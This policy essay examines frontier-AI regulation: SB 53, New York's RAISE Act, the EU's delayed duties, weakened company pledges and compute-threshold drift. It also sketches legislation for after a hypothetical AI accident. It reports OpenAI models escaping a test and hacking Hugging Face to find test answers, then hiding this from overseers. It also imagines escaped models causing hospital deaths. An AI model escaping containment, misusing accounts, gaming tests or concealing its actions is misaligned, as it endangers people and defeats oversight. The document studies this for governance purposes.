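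SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report for each one, and the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later rules, because acting too early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. Romano and Coffee disagreed over the same choice between acting early and waiting in financial law.

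The law soon failed to require a report of an important incident. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July and said the intrusion reached accounts on several other services before Hugging Face noticed. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report.

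The statute's wording makes this unsurprising. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly, and serious AI accidents have so far been even rarer.

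After the hack, California moved towards stricter rules. In September, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his administration recommended state-set standards, compulsory outside testing, emergency power to shut models down and power to limit AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so people who did not make the recommendations will decide whether to adopt them. An ordinary California bill takes effect only the following January unless two thirds of the legislature vote to speed it up (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

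New York's RAISE Act became weaker after the legislature passed it. The original bill would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act dropped that ban, lowered the fines and adopted California's definition of an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have passed. Such laws may last because they require little, which is also why many treaties last.

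The federal government has tried to remove state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which was still pending when Government Technology published *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Moses lists California's among its targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges. California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

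### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. Some of the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. Developers of high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants were to comply from 2 August 2026. Makers of products with built-in AI, such as machinery with AI-controlled safety functions, were to comply from a year later.

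An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. The European Commission had proposed it only the previous November, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was true, and enforcing duties that nobody could yet interpret might have discredited them. But large companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the extra time gives them another chance to seek exemptions.

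In this case the default favoured the rule, since the duties would have applied if the amendment had stalled for another week. But veto points do little to protect a rule when the bodies that hold them mostly want to change it. EU legislation has substantial veto points because it needs agreement between the Parliament and the member states' governments, yet the amendment passed in about eight months.

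The postponed duties are law but do not yet apply, much as the US Chemical Safety Board existed only in statute for its first seven years. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The harm from those apps is easy to picture and the victims can be identified, whereas people harmed by a biased hiring system may never find out.

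### What companies promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

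This is the free-riding problem from industry self-regulation. Critics reply that Anthropic knew it had competitors in 2023, so a promise that gives way under competition was weak from the start. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. Both sides may be right, since pausing alone may achieve little, and outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw on its own.

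Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also relaxed their voluntary bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Nobody outside the companies could enforce those bans, whereas unions could take a clothing brand to arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord. The leading developers founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to share research and good practice, but not to inspect one another.

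SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. But a developer may rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law can hold a company to its current plan but doesn't ensure that the commitments in it last.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since volunteered to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and to let them report incidents. This is much closer to how the nuclear industry's INPO works than publishing a policy is. A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) also refers to a large training run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. These offers would mean more if an insurer, a regulator or a contract penalized the company for withdrawing them.

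### How a compute threshold drifts

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order. The threshold was meant to pick out the most capable models. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, and small companies can be sure they are exempt. But the danger comes from what a model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing while the threshold stays fixed.

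If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it takes 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶. Estimates of *g* vary widely. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, which makes *g* about 1.7. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate it at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

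| Time since the threshold was set | Operations needed if *g* is 1.7 | Operations needed if *g* is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

On the faster estimate, a developer could match the original model after three years with less than 0.5 per cent of the computing, and the law would not cover the new model. Companies at the frontier may still exceed the law's computing threshold, because they also spend more on computing each year. The models most likely to escape the law are those of companies slightly behind the frontier, and these models may be just as dangerous as the ones legislators meant to cover.

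Even leading models now fall below the regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that set new performance records. The figure reportedly includes the later stages of training, which California's law also counts. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded the threshold, though.

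That exception would matter legally. According to the National Law Review, a company that has trained even one model above the line is a "frontier developer". It must have a safety plan if its revenue is above $500 million, but it needs a transparency report only for models that are themselves above the line. Anthropic could therefore remain under the law while many of its releases fall outside it.

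California legislators expected the definition to become outdated, but they removed the quickest way to update it. An early version of SB 1047 would have let a state body update the definition from 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 at first gave a similar power to the state's attorney general. To meet opponents' concerns, its sponsors replaced this power with a yearly report of recommendations to the legislature, according to the committee's 2025 analysis. The first report is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). As with any review clause, the outdated number stays in force unless a new bill passes. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. The EU set its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10²⁵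 operations, and the Commission can adjust it, or designate a model below it, without a new law.

Lowering the number would cover more models, but the number would need lowering again. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

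A model's loss can be a poor guide to its capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 149 to 137 despite a worse loss. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. He prefers to test finished models for what they can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much of the next model they build.

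Capability tests follow the danger more closely than computing thresholds do, but a developer can't know the result before paying for the training, and whoever writes the test can make it easy to pass. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria for California's review, including early certainty, simplicity and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. All of these favour a computing threshold. A drafter could use both, requiring tests above a low computing threshold and basing further duties on the results.

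### How much three years can tell

The two government institutes have survived for about three years each, which is weak evidence that they are secure. If each had the ordinary 3.6 per cent yearly risk of closing, the chance of both lasting this long would be 80 per cent (0.964⁶). Even if the true risk were 39 per cent a year, the chance would be 1 in 20. The institutes will not reach the age at which American agencies are most at risk of closing, about five years, until late 2028.

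The rules that changed are more informative than the ones that survived, because they show how people can get rid of a rule. A president could end an order and a company could end a promise without anyone else's consent. But Congress failed to override the states, and nobody has repealed SB 53. This fits the older evidence that statutes last longer than executive action, though the comparison is not fair because the statutes are also newer and milder.

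SB 1047 and its successor follow a pattern that Freitas-Groff found in Congress, where bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form. After an incident, California began to restore some of what it had removed. This is a single case, and the governor who did this had vetoed SB 1047.

None of these rules followed a catastrophe, so they can't show how AI rules fare when intense alarm fades. The hack of Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, and attention to AI has been rising since. A serious accident might produce much stricter laws with much broader support, but companies would also have more to lose from those laws once the public had lost interest.

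## Designing rules after a serious AI accident: a worked example

Suppose an American company is using a new AI model to write its own software, months before releasing it. Copies of the model break out of their test environment, rent servers through stolen accounts and spread into a firm that runs computer systems for hospitals. Hospitals in four states lose access to patient records for nine days, and 40 people die because treatment comes too late. The damage reaches $6 billion before cloud companies find and delete the last copies. Congress has about a year to act while the public is still alarmed.

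All the figures in that story are assumed, as are later ones marked "assumed". The story is plausible, though. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the hack of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions and tried to hide it.

### What to fix in the statute

Within a year of the accident, Congress can work out that somebody should have told the government sooner, but probably not which technical test would have caught the problem, because investigators will still be arguing about the cause. The statute should therefore establish the power to investigate, the duty to report and the funding, and leave tests and thresholds to rules that a regulator can revise.

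| Part | Legal form | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Power to investigate, duty to report and keep records | Statute with no end date | It continues |
| Levy and reserve | Statute with no end date | Money keeps arriving |
| Tests and thresholds | Regulator's rules, two-year term (assumed) | A simpler, stricter rule takes over |
| Emergency power to shut down a model | Statute, three-year term (assumed) | It ends |

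S. 2938, a bill now in Congress, defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and lets the energy secretary adopt another definition only if Congress approves, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. The threshold would be among the hardest parts of the law to change, even though it is likely to go out of date first.

The duty to report needs a definition of "incident" that a company's staff can apply quickly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes one. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an extreme danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help an amateur attack the electricity grid. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the developer would have to notify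 a government agency within 24 hours.

This definition covers near misses, which the Californian and European definitions mostly leave out. Nuclear operators already report them. In 2024, for example, a Connecticut utility told its regulator that a back-up containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was imminent. Ortega acknowledges that a developer could reduce its reporting by claiming less, and suggests that the agency review each case before release.

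His proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the invented accident. He notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too, and the law in the example requires them to. The law also lists four events that a developer must always report, regardless of how much computing went into the model: an escape from a test environment, entry into an outsider's computers, tampering with monitoring, and theft of a model.

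The 24-hour deadline would matter because, in the invented accident, a developer that saw the escape but didn't foresee the harm could otherwise have waited to report it until the hospitals were working again. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten after a death and 15 in other cases. Outsiders also need a way to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents.

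An investigator also needs the evidence to be preserved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The law in this example requires developers to keep these records for three years (an assumed figure) and limits who may read users' conversations.

The regulator can bring new models under its tests immediately. It must publish its evidence and wait six months (an assumed figure) before exempting a model. This deliberately makes loosening the rules slower than tightening them, which would be a bad choice if the early tests turned out to be useless.

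### Choosing the body

Congress could create an investigator, a regulator or a whole department. An investigator without enforcement powers can still have considerable influence. After an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations, but it could not order anyone to follow them (NTSB, 2026). When a House bill fell short, Homendy, Graham and their fellow board members wrote that they could not support it. The sponsors rewrote the bill with help from the board's experts, and the board then backed it, according to PBS's *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill*, although victims' families still wanted stricter timelines.

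Aviation already has a regulator to carry out the board's recommendations, but advanced AI has no equivalent. In Europe, developers investigate their own incidents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report the results.

Ortega would have one agency both investigate accidents and regulate developers. After an incident, it could examine the model and its logs, identify the cause and order every relevant developer to change its safety procedures. That would be quicker than waiting for Congress or another agency to act. The drawback is that the agency would sometimes have to conclude that its own rules had caused the accident.

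Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would start at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

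The pause guards against hollowing out because a president who refused to staff the department would leave the pause in force, much as Japan's reactors stay off if the regulator cannot approve them. But Japan's operators could expect a decision on a familiar kind of machine. AI companies would face a pause of unknown length while officials built a department from nothing, so they would have a strong reason to seek repeal rather than wait. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

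Other governments have taken the opposite approach. Forkast reports that in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new AI regulators and favour existing rules for each sector. In the invented case, a health regulator could ask why the hospitals had no working back-up, but it would have no authority over the developer's test environment.

The example therefore splits the work between a new investigator, which examines accidents, and the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models and now gets a statute and the power to regulate. The centre is also included in the advanced AI provisions of a draft bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The regulator must publicly answer each of the investigator's recommendations within 90 days,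 a deadline assumed for this example.

Lewis's formula gives a rough estimate of the investigator's chance of survival. With a statute, a single director and a budget request that bypasses the president's budget office, the investigator would have about an 80 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Without the bypass, the chance falls to 43 per cent. Adding regulatory powers would raise the chance from 80 to 93 per cent, so by this formula Ortega's single agency would be more likely to last. The example keeps the investigator separate from the regulator, despite the lower odds, so that the investigator is free to criticise it.

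A president can probably fire the director, so the law should not rely on the director alone. It requires career staff to publish the facts of each serious accident within 120 days (an assumed figure), even without the director's approval, and a court could enforce that deadline.

### Sizing the levy and the reserve

Assume that the investigator costs $80 million a year and that the companies it covers earn $200 billion a year from AI. The levy then takes 0.04 per cent of revenue:

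80 million / 200 billion = 0.0004

A company earning $40 billion would pay $16 million a year. The law should fix the total sum, adjusted for costs, and divide it among companies by revenue. If it fixed the percentage instead, the fund would collect too much in a boom and too little in a slump. The law should also use revenue, not training computation, to determine which companies pay, so that a company cannot escape the levy by training more efficiently.

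A gap in funding would quickly cost the investigator its staff. NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* notes that the vast majority of that agency's budget goes on its workforce. To survive a four-year lapse in the levy, the AI investigator needs a reserve. Assume that costs rise by 4 per cent a year, that the reserve earns 3 per cent, and that the agency draws each year's money on 1 January. In the first year without a levy it spends $83.2 million, and in the fourth $93.6 million. The amount it needs at the start is

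83.2 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³), where *r* = 1.04 / 1.03

This comes to about $338 million. Adding $42 million (assumed) for one unusually large investigation makes $380 million.

| Year without a levy | Reserve at the start | Spending | Left at the end, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $380m | $83m | $306m |
| 2 | $306m | $87m | $226m |
| 3 | $226m | $90m | $140m |
| 4 | $140m | $94m | $48m |

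Congress should fill the reserve in the first year, when support is greatest. Under the assumed figures, the levy would raise $460 million that year, or 0.23 per cent of revenue, and fall to 0.04 per cent afterwards. Collecting the reserve over ten years would be easier on companies, but the reserve would still be mostly empty if a lapse came in the third year.

A four-year reserve would not have been enough for the oil spill fund, whose tax went uncollected for more than 11 years. On the same assumptions, an 11-year reserve would cost about $960 million. Critics would complain that so much money was sitting idle, and an investigator that needs 11 years to win back its funding may no longer have a good case for receiving it.

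To avoid the trouble at the consumer finance bureau, the money should arrive every quarter without a request from the director.

### Review dates and a fallback

The main statute has no end date. An independent auditor reports on it after three years and every four years after that (assumed intervals), comparing what companies paid with what investigators found. The first report would arrive before the agency turns five, the age at which American agencies have been most likely to close. It would give the agency's defenders better evidence than memories of the accident, though it might also help the agency's opponents.

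The emergency power to shut down a model can safely expire because officials will want to renew it, as they do with surveillance powers.

Technical tests should expire too, so that developers don't run 2028 tests on 2034 models. If each renewal has an assumed 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one failure in ten renewals over 20 years is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the regulator misses a renewal, the fallback requires developers to get individual approval for each new frontier model before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. Developers would find this slower than passing a standard test, so they would press the regulator to update its tests.

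A regulator with no staff would approve nothing, and the fallback would become an indefinite pause like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. To prevent this, a developer that has waited 90 days (an assumed figure) could go to an outside assessor that the investigator chooses. A Connecticut pilot will soon provide some evidence on such assessors. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the pilot, which runs from 2027 to 2030 and lets state officials approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet safety standards.

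### What belongs in a treaty

A treaty made quickly will have to be modest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, in one account because it seemed likely to preserve America's lead. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting them.

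The treaty in this example therefore doesn't limit how capable a country's models may be. It requires governments to warn each other about escaped systems, preserve evidence and give foreign investigators access to it. Members apply the same reporting duty to every model sold in their markets, wherever the developer is based, just as ports apply the same rules to foreign ships. A technical annex lists the kinds of incident that must be reported, and new kinds are added by tacit acceptance, meaning that they join the list unless enough governments object.

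Governments could find even this difficult. Hatz describes research on American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complicated safety technology requires a lot of trust because each side may expose secrets. Describing what an escaped model did reveals less than sharing the design of the defences that failed.

Informal cooperation is quicker to set up but easy to abandon. The international network of AI safety institutes had no treaty, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says its coordinating role has become increasingly nominal since the United States withdrew from joint testing.

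### What to leave to industry and its insurers

An industry body can do work that a government would do badly, such as sending engineers from one developer to judge another's containment. The law requires every large developer to join such a body and to carry $3 billion of accident insurance (an assumed figure). As in the nuclear industry, a mutual insurer reads the inspection reports and can raise a careless member's premium or deny the member coverage.

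*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear security which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on how well they govern themselves, not only on whether they meet the legal minimum. AI insurers would start with much less information. With few past accidents to base prices on, they might charge too little or refuse to insure anyone.

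Congress should be careful about copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiation damage at the most insurance available to it. With a cap of $3 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $3 billion of damage from the invented accident. The rules in this example require the insurance but don't cap liability.

Anthropic has offered to admit evaluators, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators of this kind to have a right to publish. *The Law of Stop* points out that his version would be voluntary and rest on a contract. If the insurer made such evaluators a condition of cover, a company that dismissed them would lose its insurance and, under the example's law, its right to operate.

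### Testing the package

| Shock | What fails first | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile government | New investigations | Unspent money rises and reports stop |
| A missed renewal | Recruitment, or approvals | Vacancies, or a growing queue |
| A major state leaves the treaty | Early warning from its developers | Outsiders discover accidents first |
| The threshold stops working | Coverage of the tests | Incidents involve models outside the tests |

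Suppose a hostile president takes office in the third year and installs a director who opens no investigations. The agency still receives the levy, and if it spends only $30 million of its $80 million (assumed), its published accounts will show the unspent $50 million within a year.

A drafter could easily make the mistake of lowering the levy whenever the reserve is full. Companies would then pay less each time the director left money unspent, so they would gain from an inactive agency. The law should instead send any money the investigator has not committed within 18 months (an assumed figure) to state attorneys general for their own AI investigations. An administration that wanted fewer investigations would then have a reason to let its own investigator use the money.

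Silence from the investigator is another sign. Michigan Public's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes* (2025) reports that in December 2025, less than a year after the Washington collision, the chair of the NTSB publicly attacked a provision in a defence bill that would have rolled back safety improvements, calling it a "safety whitewash". If Congress weakened the AI rules and the investigator said nothing, outsiders should suspect that somebody had told it to keep quiet.

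A missed renewal would do less damage. If Congress abolished the levy, the reserve would pay salaries for four years, but recruitment could suffer well before the money ran out because good engineers might not take a job with a known end date. If the regulator failed to renew its tests, the individual approvals would begin, and the length of the queue would show whether the regulator still had enough staff.

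If a major state left the treaty, its developers would still have to report incidents involving models they sold in member countries, but not incidents involving models used only at home. Other countries might first learn of an accident from their own network operators, as Europeans learned of the ruthenium release in 2017 from monitoring stations. Technical checks cannot fully replace cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models while they run, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that wants to evade it.

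A change in technology would weaken the package without anyone intending it. Ansari explains that a developer can get more from a model by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times and choosing the best answer. A capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers once might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when answering. A training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. The regulator could still see the problem because the fixed list of reportable events would still apply. If more than a fifth (an assumed figure) of serious incidents in a year involved models its tests didn't cover, the law would require it to revise the threshold within six months.

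That mechanism works only if someone reports the incidents. Developers can compress capable models to run on ordinary computers, and Ansari treats these compressed models as a gap in the controls that commercial providers operate. Individuals who run them on their own laptops are unlikely to have anyone responsible for reporting incidents.

The tests would probably fail before any other part of the package, because competent people have to keep rewriting them. In the worst case, two of the shocks combine and a hostile government inherits an ageing threshold. It could then undermine the rules without repealing anything or firing anyone, by renewing the same tests every two years as newer models made them obsolete. The fallback would never start, because no renewal would have failed. An observer should therefore check what changed at the last renewal, and whether the best models on the market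 could have failed the tests.

### Objections

Much of the evidence behind this design comes from reactors, ships and chemical plants, which change slowly. According to Hatz, critics also say that AI has many more uses than a nuclear weapon, is harder to detect, depends more on private companies and provokes more disagreement about its risks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. At that pace, models change as much in a two-year test cycle as they previously did in a four-year one.

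Hatz answers that comparing two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because it can show what will not work. The package also draws less on nuclear engineering than on how legislatures behave. Whatever they are regulating, legislatures forget, run short of time and leave defaults in place. But neither point shows that the tests would work. If AI changes faster than any regulator can write rules, the package will have to rely mostly on the investigator, the reporting duty and the insurance.

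Rivalry between states increases the disadvantages of restraint. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to pausing at home without an international agreement. Most of the package would put a country at less of a disadvantage than a pause. A levy of 0.04 per cent is too small to decide the race, and a country also loses time when its own systems escape. The individual approvals are the exception, since a 90-day delay could matter to companies that are only a few months apart.

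Hatz reviews research on races between rivals, including a model in which investment in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A company that has passed a government test might similarly take more chances, which is a reason to make companies pay for accidents even when they have complied with every rule.

The last objections concern haste. The Sanders and Casar bill bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors have said that today's models can already do this. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models already in use, as Reason argues. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and accepts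 that a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. If Congress had entrenched such definitions in the month after an accident, correcting them could have taken years.

The package tries to avoid this by making the means of learning permanent and the conclusions temporary. That is not completely neutral, because a permanent investigator will keep finding things to investigate, and a secure levy will pay for it even if the danger turns out to be small. Congress could still repeal the law by an ordinary vote, and the auditor's reports would give it a reason to do so.

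Supporters of the ban could object that relying on an investigator to learn from accidents assumes people will survive them and be able to make corrections. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. If he is right, a hasty ban that stops some harmless systems is a much smaller mistake than a careful law that arrives too late. Reports of near misses would give some warning, but nobody knows whether a system capable of that much harm would produce any near misses first.
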